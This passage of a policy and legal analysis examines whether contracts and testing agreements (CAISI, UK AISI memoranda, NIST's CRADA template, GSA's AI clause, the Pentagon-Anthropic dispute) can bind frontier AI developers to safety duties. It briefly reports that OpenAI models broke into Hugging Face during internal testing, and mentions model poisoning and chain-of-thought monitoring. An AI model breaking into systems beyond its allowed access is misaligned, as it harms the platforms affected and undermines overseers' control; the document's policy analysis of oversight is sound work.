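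Careful drafting can answer much of the disclosure argument. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system that NASA runs. A contract could likewise penalize a developer for concealing a failed test but not for failing it. The developer might still have some reason to stay silent, for fear that the agency would buy from someone else after reading the result. Immature standards are less of an obstacle if the contract requires a test without setting a passing score, as the sample audit clause would for loss of control.

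Aviation and nuclear power are also awkward precedents for a purely voluntary system, because both combine voluntary bodies with binding rules. Sanger points out that Boeing cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly. In the United States, a company needs a federal license to operate a nuclear plant. A proposal in Lawfare takes finance as its model instead. The securities industry governs itself through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but FINRA's rules are binding and the government can approve or change them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the Accord's companies plan to use, has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

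The events of 2026 count against relying on companies' own safeguards. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed further incidents. Sanger observes that the companies discovered virtually all of them after the fact. The disclosures are evidence for voluntary openness only to the extent that the companies chose to make them. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough.

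Londoño has himself criticized a voluntary arrangement that the public cannot inspect. In August, after reports that the White House would not publish its testing framework, he asked how people would know that a tested model could be properly constrained. He also asked whether a lab that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage if the government had approved the model. Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) includes both questions. The parties to a voluntary agreement could answer the first by publishing their results, but they could also change their minds.

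De Mooy's account of the same framework casts doubt on how voluntary it was. In the eight weeks after the June order, she writes, the review ran informally, with no published criteria or fixed timelines. It had no legal basis, only government pressure behind it, and the labs probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. During those weeks the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout.

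This history weakens the case for keeping agreements voluntary more than the arguments about aviation or disclosure do. In the summer of 2026, developers faced unwritten demands rather than the free cooperation that defenders of voluntary agreements compare with binding terms. Under a contract, they would at least have known what they had to do and when they had done enough. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, and she proposes publishing the thresholds. Export rules for encryption long worked this way, with the government publishing the key lengths that triggered controls and keeping its assessment methods classified.

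### Buy without conditions

The Pentagon's case starts from the principle that elected governments, not their suppliers, decide how to use military force. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department "will not let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). A writer in Lawfare, who also thinks Anthropic's concerns were serious, similarly argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions the jet could fly.

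Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has given the most practical version of the argument. He spent three months discussing possible uses of Anthropic's models with the company. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic offered one exception to its usage policy when he raised defense against a Chinese hypersonic missile, and another when he raised a drone swarm. Michael concluded that exceptions could not work, because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. The Pentagon then began insisting on permission for all lawful uses.

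He also feared that a supplier might fail the military during an emergency. In December 2025 he asked Dario Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and an Anthropic model that could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged him. According to Fortune (2026), Michael later raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Castro disagrees with the Pentagon's tactics but fairly summarizes its position, which is that obeying the law is the government's responsibility and a vendor does not need to build that obligation into its code.

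Anthropic said in a statement that it was the Pentagon's "prerogative" to select contractors that share its vision, but refused to remove the safeguards. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) adds that restrictions on how customers use a technology are extremely common, and that a buyer who dislikes a contract can find a different one, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. Castro notes that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely impose operational limits on their products. He thinks technical limits could back up the military's own oversight while the Pentagon keeps the final say over lawful use.

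These replies defend a supplier's right to set limits. The more important reply for safety duties on developers is that the Pentagon's own fears are reasons to impose them. A military that worries about a poisoned model should want to inspect the model, test every new version and hear about changes in advance. One that worries about losing a model mid-mission should want a contractual promise of continued service. None of these protections gives the developer any say over missions. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), a law professor with experience at the Federal Trade Commission writes that procurement officials would ordinarily be the ones insisting on technical safeguards.

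One of the Pentagon's arguments, about speed, also applies to developer duties. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Tillipman, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A required test can delay a model, and if Hegseth is right, some tests are not worth the delay, though the memo gives no way to tell which ones. He also told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read to cover technical filters as well as contract terms. If that is what Hegseth meant, a duty to keep a safety filter running could conflict with his instructions.

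Contractors object to conditions that come from the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents more than 340 companies, commented on GSA's first draft and again on a revised one. Its main complaint in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), its response to the revised draft, is that GSA wrote the clause as if every contractor owned the model it uses. Most contractors buy access from a developer and either build something on top of the model or use it in their work.

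Several of the clause's requirements are hard for such a company to meet. It would have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes to the model, and report any change that weakens the model's safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it. But a contractor may not learn of a change until the developer publishes release notes. Under the clause, a contractor can show due diligence over its suppliers either by passing the requirements on to them or by obtaining a signed statement that they have complied. The Coalition says neither will work, because the large developers sell on standard terms they won't negotiate and don't sign statements for each customer's contract.

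Its other complaints concern scope and cost:

- The clause applies when a model will process government data, and a cautious contracting officer could add it to contracts that barely involve AI.
- A contractor must report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours, which the Coalition expects to produce a stream of trivial notices.
- Companies whose staff use AI as an everyday office tool might have to log every use.
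- If the government ends a contract because the contractor failed to correct a breach of the clause's neutrality and truthfulness rules, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the system. The officer fills in the maximum as a percentage of the contract's value, so bidders can't price the risk in advance.

In its comments on the first draft, the Coalition predicted that burdens like these would reduce the number of bidders and raise prices. NetChoice, another trade association, warns in *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* that leading AI providers could leave the federal market. Both groups represent companies that would bear the costs. In its letters, the Coalition does not estimate those costs or name any company that intends to leave.

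The complaint about control is more persuasive, because it follows from the way companies resell AI, but it is a reason to place the duty on a different company. The Coalition suggests that GSA negotiate terms directly with frontier developers and publish a list of those it accepts, so that contractors don't have to. The company that knows about weakened guardrails would then have the duty to report them. GSA would still have to persuade developers to accept terms that they refuse from resellers.

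The contractors also support keeping essential safety features. GSA's first draft would have barred a model from refusing requests because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". The Coalition warned that this might force suppliers to remove the guardrails that stop a model from explaining how to build weapons, and asked for an exception for essential safety safeguards.

The Pentagon's view and the contractors' view are hard to reconcile. If agencies bought AI on ordinary commercial terms, as the contractors would like, they would have to accept the usage restrictions that commercial suppliers commonly impose, which the Pentagon refuses to do. The administration is also making policy through purchasing, since GSA's clause would require models to be "neutral, nonpartisan" tools. The government already puts conditions on AI purchases, and the remaining disagreement is about which conditions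 to set.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement between supporters of contract duties and their opponents is about values, such as how much public debate a safety rule needs. The rest depends on questions of fact:

1. What have developers shared with the American and British testing institutes, and did anything oblige them to? The voluntary position gains if companies have handed over unreleased models and unwelcome results under agreements with no legal force.
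2. Do civilian purchasing rules reach the developer, or do they stop at the reseller? The contractors' complaint is strongest if the rules place duties on companies that cannot perform them.
3. What do defense agreements require developers to do? Supporters need examples of testing, reporting or inspection duties, because limits on military use are a different kind of promise.
4. When a company breaks a security or safety term, does the government act? Tillipman's doubts about remedies apply to developers only if officials lack effective penalties or decline to use them.
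5. How much do frontier developers want the government's business, and do they extend its terms to the models they sell to everyone else? If they would sooner lose the sale, contract duties will cover few models, and the case for a statute grows stronger.
6. How long do contract duties last, and who can waive them? Tillipman and Castro are right about durability if a new official can drop a safety clause without telling anyone.

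## Testing agreements with the US and UK AI institutes

Developers already let two government bodies test models before release: CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. This testing takes place under signed agreements, which could contain a safety duty that a company owes to a government. The British memoranda expressly disclaim legal force. The American agreements are harder to judge because CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced them in press releases that summarize the terms but do not reproduce the texts.

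### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

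The announcement does not define a "major" model or specify how many days before release the institute would get access. A company that handed over a model the evening before its launch would satisfy that wording. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcoming an agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models", a description that is not limited to major models. The memoranda themselves may be more precise. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold confidential commercial information, so the access terms might be blacked out.

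NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the testing continued. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, its main work stayed much the same, and it was to continue with voluntary agreements, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

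In May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that CAISI had "renegotiated" its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not list the changed terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before a model's public release, assessments afterwards, and related research. Experts from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

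Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. A tester who sees only the public version learns how well these safeguards work, but may not learn what the model could do without them. NIST reports that developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, but this wording doesn't establish whether the agreements require them to do so.

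By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is good evidence that companies will hand over sensitive models under agreements that may have no legal force. It is weaker evidence of full coverage, because NIST's total does not separate pre-release from post-release tests or break them down by company. Neither announcement names Meta, which later signed the White House Accord. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

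Even the press releases are an unreliable record. White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement about its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished an executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### NIST's template for a binding research agreement

CAISI also uses CRADAs, the research agreements that bind both sides. In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software that lets organizations compute together without exposing their data. The two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

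Organizations that join NIST's AI Consortium, a research group on measuring AI, generally sign a CRADA too. NIST renamed and broadened the consortium in 2026 and sent existing members amendments to their agreements. Membership does not include pre-release testing, however. The only public statement that members may make about the consortium, given in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

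NIST's public general template for these agreements, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), shows the terms NIST starts from when it intends to bind a company. The template is not the text of any testing agreement, and the parties can change its terms in an appendix.

The parties describe their work in a research plan, so a promise of access to a model would go there. Under Article 3 they perform the plan "on a reasonable efforts basis", so a developer that tried to prepare a test version but ran out of time before launch could argue that it had kept its promise. Article 11.10 makes the time periods in the plan "only good faith guidelines". A drafter would have to override both articles to create a firm duty to give access thirty days before release.

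Two other provisions limit the developer's obligations. Article 11.8 leaves each party in "sole and exclusive control" of its own staff and operations, so the developer would still decide when to release a model, even after a bad test. Article 11.3 makes the document the parties' entire agreement on its subject, so a developer's earlier public pledges about testing would not be part of the contract unless the parties wrote them in.

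Under the template, the company may disclose only the proprietary information that the research plan needs, and NIST may use that information only for the plan. The parties exchange the data that their work produces, and each may use it for its own purposes, subject to its other obligations. Control over an unwelcome result may depend on who ran the test, because data that the company creates alone at its own facilities can count as proprietary. Before either side publishes, the other has thirty days to check for trade secrets and unpatented inventions. NIST usually needs the company's written consent to disclose anything proprietary, but the company has no general veto over embarrassing findings.

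Either party can end the agreement on thirty days' written notice, without giving a reason. A developer five weeks from launch could therefore give notice, let the agreement lapse, and release the model without government testing. NIST can also end the agreement immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of its partner.

The articles on liability deal mostly with accidents and claims by third parties. The government does not pay for damage to equipment the company lends it. The company must cover the government's losses from claims that arise when the company uses NIST's research. Neither side gives a warranty. No article sets a sum the company owes if it fails to do its share of the work.

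The people who signed the agreement must resolve disputes jointly. While they try, both sides keep working under the direction of the head of the NIST unit involved. If they cannot agree, either party may terminate at once. The template names no arbitrator or court, and an unresolved dispute allows a developer that wants to stop cooperating to do so. A CRADA on these terms is a real contract, but a developer could leave it almost as easily as an MOU.

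### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing, led by security agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use the framework to ask whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to such a model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

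The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking could fall outside it, whereas the Accord's controls cover both biological and cyber risks.

The order allows access to a model for "up to" thirty days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Thirty days is the maximum, so a single day of access would fit the wording. Many accounts instead describe the order as providing thirty days of access before public release.

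The order does not authorize mandatory preclearance, and section 5(c) provides that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, against the government or any other person. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the order the same way in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, but sees practical reasons to take part, since a company might influence the choice of trusted partners and gain credibility with national security agencies. Another law firm, Skadden, suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

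The order does not prevent a binding agreement, because Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the CRADA statute. NIST could still sign a contract in which a developer promised access thirty days before every release. A company could refuse to sign, and the contract would let NIST test a model without letting it block the release, though an opponent might still call this preclearance.

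Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) confirms that the order does not require publication.

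Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document they discussed as a draft and said it was unclear whether the text was final. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Agreement in a meeting can sometimes form a contract, but the officials described the framework as voluntary, which is strong evidence that nobody meant to be bound.

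Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy and voluntariness are most harmful in combination, because a voluntary promise depends mainly on the embarrassment of breaking it in public, and outsiders cannot criticize a company for breaking a promise they don't know about. A secret agreement can still be enforceable if it is a binding contract, like the classified contracts that intelligence agencies sign.

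### The British memoranda

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs UK AISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and the government published all three in full. They cover public services, scientific research and economic growth as well as security, so testing is a small part of each.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came first, in February, and is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". In it, Anthropic and the government agree to continue their research with UK AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It does not mention access to unreleased models.

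The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) repeats the sentence on legal effect, and its wording on testing is more tentative. Cooperation under the memorandum "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI through a new program for sharing technical information. OpenAI accurately describes the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" various opportunities.

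Google DeepMind made the most specific promise, in December. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". But the text does not define "priority" or specify how long before a model's release access must begin, and this memorandum, too, is "voluntary, not legally binding".

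The phrase "without prejudice" allows separate contracts. For example, a confidentiality agreement for a particular test could bind both sides even though the memorandum does not.

The Google DeepMind text also separates testing from government purchasing. Taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for government work. This is a sensible protection against favoritism, but it also means that the department does not plan to penalize Google in the next tender if the company stops giving access. A British agency could still make testing a condition of a particular purchase if it required the same of every bidder, but the duty would then come from the purchase contract.

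The companies were cooperating with UK AISI before they signed the memoranda. UK AISI and Google DeepMind had already worked together for two years, including on frontier model testing, when they signed a separate research memorandum in December 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The new memorandum provides for shared data, joint publications and research, initially on how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and how AI affects economic activity. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe it as a partnership on foundational safety and security research. Anthropic's and OpenAI's memoranda also refer to existing partnerships with UK AISI.

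The two institutes also work together. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* commits the US and UK governments, in equally general terms, to developing measurement practices and exchanging staff. A developer that cooperates with one institute may therefore end up dealing with both.

### What a court could award

The table shows whether each document has the elements of a binding agreement, as far as its public wording or official description allows. It leaves out authority to sign, which matters only if the other elements are present.

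| Document | Intent to be bound | What the parties exchange | Definite terms | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda of 2024 | Doubtful, since MOUs usually disclaim it | Access to models for testing and feedback | "Major" models, with no announced deadline | None announced |
| US agreements of May 2026 | Unknown, since NIST does not name the type of agreement | Access to models for testing and feedback | None announced | None announced |
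| NIST's CRADA template | Yes | Research contributions from each side | Whatever the research plan contains, subject to "reasonable efforts" | Termination |
| US framework of August 2026 | No, on the officials' description | Access to models for a say in choosing trusted partners | Up to 30 days in the order, the rest unpublished | None in the order |
| UK memoranda | No, expressly | Cooperation in several fields | Few, though Google DeepMind's runs for 36 months | None |

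The American testing agreements come closest to being contracts, though it is unclear whether they are. There is probably consideration, because a company that hands over a model gets expert testing in return. The lack of a deadline is a bigger problem, and an agreement with the usual disclaimer of legal effect would not be a contract.

If CAISI instead had a binding contract for access to every new frontier model thirty days before release, the government could sue if the developer released a model before CAISI could test it. The government would then have to decide what remedy to seek.

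The ordinary remedy would be money damages, which aim to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had performed. CAISI would have had thirty days with a model and a set of test results, neither of which has a market price. A judge might award the cost of the staff and computing power that CAISI had reserved for the test, or a token sum. If hackers later used the model against a federal agency, the losses could be large, but the government would have to prove that the test would have revealed the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it in time. Proving that the developer would have fixed it is especially difficult when the contract lets the developer decide whether to release the model.

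A judge could instead order the developer to hand over the model, a remedy called specific performance. Courts consider it when damages would not make up for the breach and the duty is clear enough for a court to supervise. After release, CAISI could test the public version without a court order, but an order would still be useful for obtaining a version without safeguards. It would come too late to protect the public during the first weeks of use, but tests of that version could inform fixes and the testing of the next model.

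The most useful court order would stop the release until CAISI had finished testing. To get one, the government would have to learn of the launch in advance, persuade a judge to act within days, and have a contract in which the developer had promised to wait. NIST's announcements describe access to models, but nothing in them suggests that a company agreed to delay a release for testing.

The government also has no payment to withhold, because federal money cannot go to the company under a CRADA and the testing agreements are not purchases. CAISI's simplest response to a breach would be to end the agreement, but it would then lose access to the company's next model as well.

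### The record of voluntary access

The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that testing led to fixes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reports that the two companies had described "concrete security improvements" to their systems that resulted from CAISI's research and evaluations, carried out with UK AISI. According to the report, outside testers helped identify security problems and the companies acted on the findings, although they had no known duty to do so.

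This account may still be accurate, even though NIST and the companies all had reason to present the work as a success. The larger limitation is that it concerned security holes, which developers want to fix anyway because customers will not trust a product that attackers can take over. Voluntary access is harder to rely on when the government's finding would hurt the company, for example by delaying a release for three months while a competitor launches. Neither NIST's 2025 account nor its May 2026 announcement describes a company that postponed a release because of a test.

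AI companies cooperated further with the US government in the summer of 2026. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. But this came after the export controls on Anthropic's models, so the evaluations that CAISI completed between August 2024 and May 2026 are better evidence of how companies cooperate voluntarily.

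Those evaluations also give some support to the argument that companies disclose more when a bad result carries no legal penalty, because companies shared models without safeguards, which are among the most sensitive things a developer owns. But they may have shared them because they trusted CAISI to keep them secure, and a contract can include confidentiality terms just as an MOU can.

People outside the government cannot judge how often access came late or not at all, because NIST's announcements do not list which models CAISI tested, when it received them or which releases it missed. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps in the June order's voluntary system: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order allows all three, so none of them would break a promise.

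Access before release helps with dangers that begin when the public gets a model, but some dangers begin earlier. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a government test timed to the launch might have come too late. An agreement meant to catch such incidents would need to give the government access during training, or when a developer first lets a model use tools on the company's network.

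### CAISI's capacity

A right of access is useful only if the government has people who can examine the model. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The companies CAISI tests are mostly American.

Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

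CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in the same period. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while agencies carried out the new executive order. It kept testing models internally. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had still not resumed publication.

By then, two former officials told Associated Press, the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry, and nobody can check whether this happens while the findings stay secret. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

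Developers have been among CAISI's defenders. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve the center's role and asked policymakers to give it more money. It makes sense that a company would like a government tester that finds weaknesses but cannot block a product. The support is still useful, because a developer that wants a capable CAISI has less reason to resist a contract that gives CAISI access.

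Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A contract for testing agents would therefore have to require records of each step as well as access to the model.

CAISI's size also limits how strict a testing contract could reasonably be. If a developer had to wait for CAISI's report before releasing a model, a staff shortage there could delay the release. The contract would need a deadline after which the developer could go ahead, like the one in OpenAI's plan for legislation. On a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI might often miss that deadline.

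## Civilian purchasing rules: from OMB memos to contract clauses

CAISI has no payment to withhold if a developer breaks a testing agreement, but an agency that buys a model can withhold payment. The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a standard AI clause that uses this leverage. GSA released drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. A company that signs a contract containing the clause takes on legal duties to the government, but most of them protect government data, and the model's developer may owe none of them.

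### From a White House memo to a developer's duty

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues numbered memos that tell federal agencies how to buy and use AI. These memos bind agencies but not their suppliers. If an agency leaves a required term out of a contract, the agency has disobeyed OMB, but the supplier still has to meet only the terms it signed.

An instruction from the White House reaches a developer in four steps:

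1. OMB issues a memo, often to carry out an executive order.
2. An agency turns the memo into a contract clause and includes it in a solicitation, the document that invites bids.
3. A company signs the contract and becomes the contractor.
4. If the contractor didn't develop the model, it puts the same term into its own agreement with the developer. This is the flow-down.

GSA's first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) turned one instruction to agencies into a duty for contractors. An April 2025 OMB memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to assess the likely effects of certain AI systems before using them, which they can't do without information about the model. The draft therefore required contractors to supply existing documents containing whatever the agency needed for its assessment. A reseller would have had to get those documents from the developer.

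The March draft also required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI systems implemented, at the government's request, any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. A new memo could then have added to a supplier's duties without anyone amending the contract. This would suit a government that wanted to tighten safety requirements as models improved. But bidders would have had to set prices without knowing what future directives would require, and a supplier could have met the "commercial efforts" standard without achieving much.

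GSA issued the clause through a class deviation, an approved departure from an agency's regulation for a whole category of purchases. This lets the agency act before it completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires GSA's purchasing staff to follow the deviation text instead of the published regulation.

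As part of the administration's cuts to its purchasing rules, the same memorandum requires agencies to minimize any that lack a basis in a statute or executive order, or are not essential to sound procurement. But it allows a deviation to add language that an executive order or OMB memo requires. An OMB memo calling for model testing would therefore give GSA a clear basis for a testing clause. Without such a memo, GSA would have to argue that testing is essential to sound purchasing.

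GSA's regulation also can't require contractors to certify something unless a federal statute on certifications allows it. A rule requiring every bidder to certify that its model passed a safety test would have to meet that statute's conditions, so GSA could more easily ask for the test report.

The third step can fail for contracts signed before the clause took effect. GSA's regulation lets a contracting officer add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", so the government may have to offer something in return. For contracts on its schedule of pre-negotiated offers, GSA will add the clause through periodic updates and mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

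Courts occasionally read a clause into a contract when an official has left it out. In *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), a case about a canceled Army housing project, the Court of Claims added a missing termination clause because regulations with the force of law required it. A court is unlikely to do the same for an OMB memo, which is an instruction to agencies and not a regulation. It might be more willing to do so for GSA's deviation, but GSA has not yet put that through formal rulemaking, so an official who wants the duty to apply should make sure the clause is in the contract.

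### What the OMB memos ask of suppliers

The Biden administration's memo M-24-10, issued in March 2024, set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the impact of these systems, test them in realistic conditions and monitor them afterwards. "Safety" here meant the consequences of a particular government use, such as controlling a dam or helping to diagnose a patient. The memo did not address whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

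M-24-18, issued that autumn, covered purchasing. For systems that affected rights or safety, it called for contract terms requiring suppliers to disclose serious incidents and malfunctions, normally within 72 hours. This was close to the reporting duty that supporters of safety contracts want. But M-24-18 applied only to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it eleven days later, so it can't have affected many contracts.

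Its replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, both date from 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. It still requires testing, impact assessments and monitoring for what it calls high-impact AI, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. M-25-22 covers purchasing, and its terms for suppliers mostly concern data and competition. Suppliers may not train their models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Agencies should also secure the right to move their data to another supplier and favor American AI.

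Contractors have argued against GSA's clause by citing M-25-22, which requires agencies to communicate "clear and specific requirements" to suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that the June draft fell short because it applied whenever a large language model (LLM) "processed" government data. Other software often cleans or sorts the data before the model receives it, and the draft left unclear whether those steps counted. The Coalition can't sue GSA for ignoring the memo, but it can embarrass the agency by citing it. GSA later narrowed the test.

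### The "woke AI" order and its penalty

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set out two "Unbiased AI Principles", under which the LLMs that agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order directed agencies to require compliance in their LLM contracts, and to charge the supplier the cost of taking a system out of use if they terminated the contract for noncompliance after giving the supplier a reasonable time to fix the problem.

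OMB's M-26-04, issued in December 2025, explained how agencies should apply the order. They were to ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarizes how a model was built and tested. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. GSA released its first draft clause on 6 March.

That draft put the order's penalty into contract language. The contractor would pay "reasonable decommissioning costs" if an agency terminated the contract for cause because the contractor had not complied with the principles. A government can therefore make a contractor financially liable for how its model behaves, even under a standard as contestable as neutrality. It can do the same for safety filters, which are easier to test than political bias.

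Courts are also less likely to reject this penalty as a punishment, because the cost of removing a system is a real loss that an agency can document with invoices. A safety clause could work the same way. If a developer weakened a model's protection against cyber misuse and the agency had to replace the model, the supplier would pay for the replacement. Nobody would need to estimate the harm from an attack that never happened.

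The March draft would have been difficult to enforce, however. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system followed the principles, so a few biased answers would not prove a breach if the contractor had tried to prevent them. The draft also omitted the period for fixing problems, which the order required. Contractors would have had to pay decommissioning costs only for breaking the neutrality and truthfulness rules. A contractor that concealed a security incident would have faced the ordinary remedies for breach, but not those costs.

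### GSA's drafts of March and June 2026

GSA released the first draft through the comment process for schedule updates, not through formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Contractors initially had two weeks, until 20 March, to respond (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). The release came just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026), and the draft's license for "any lawful Government purpose" resembles what the Pentagon had demanded.

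GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June and asked for comments before deciding whether to issue a deviation, start a formal rulemaking, or do both (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The table compares the two drafts.

| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| License | Any lawful government purpose, for the length of the contract | Only the purposes and work described in the contract or order, using commercially available features |
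| Refusals under supplier policy | Forbidden, though nobody had to retrain the model | Commentators disagree about whether the ban remained |
| Precedence | The clause overrides the commercial terms of the contractor and of any company supplying the AI | The clause still overrides commercial terms |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All LLMs used and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets another date |
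| Notice and cure | None before termination | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause |
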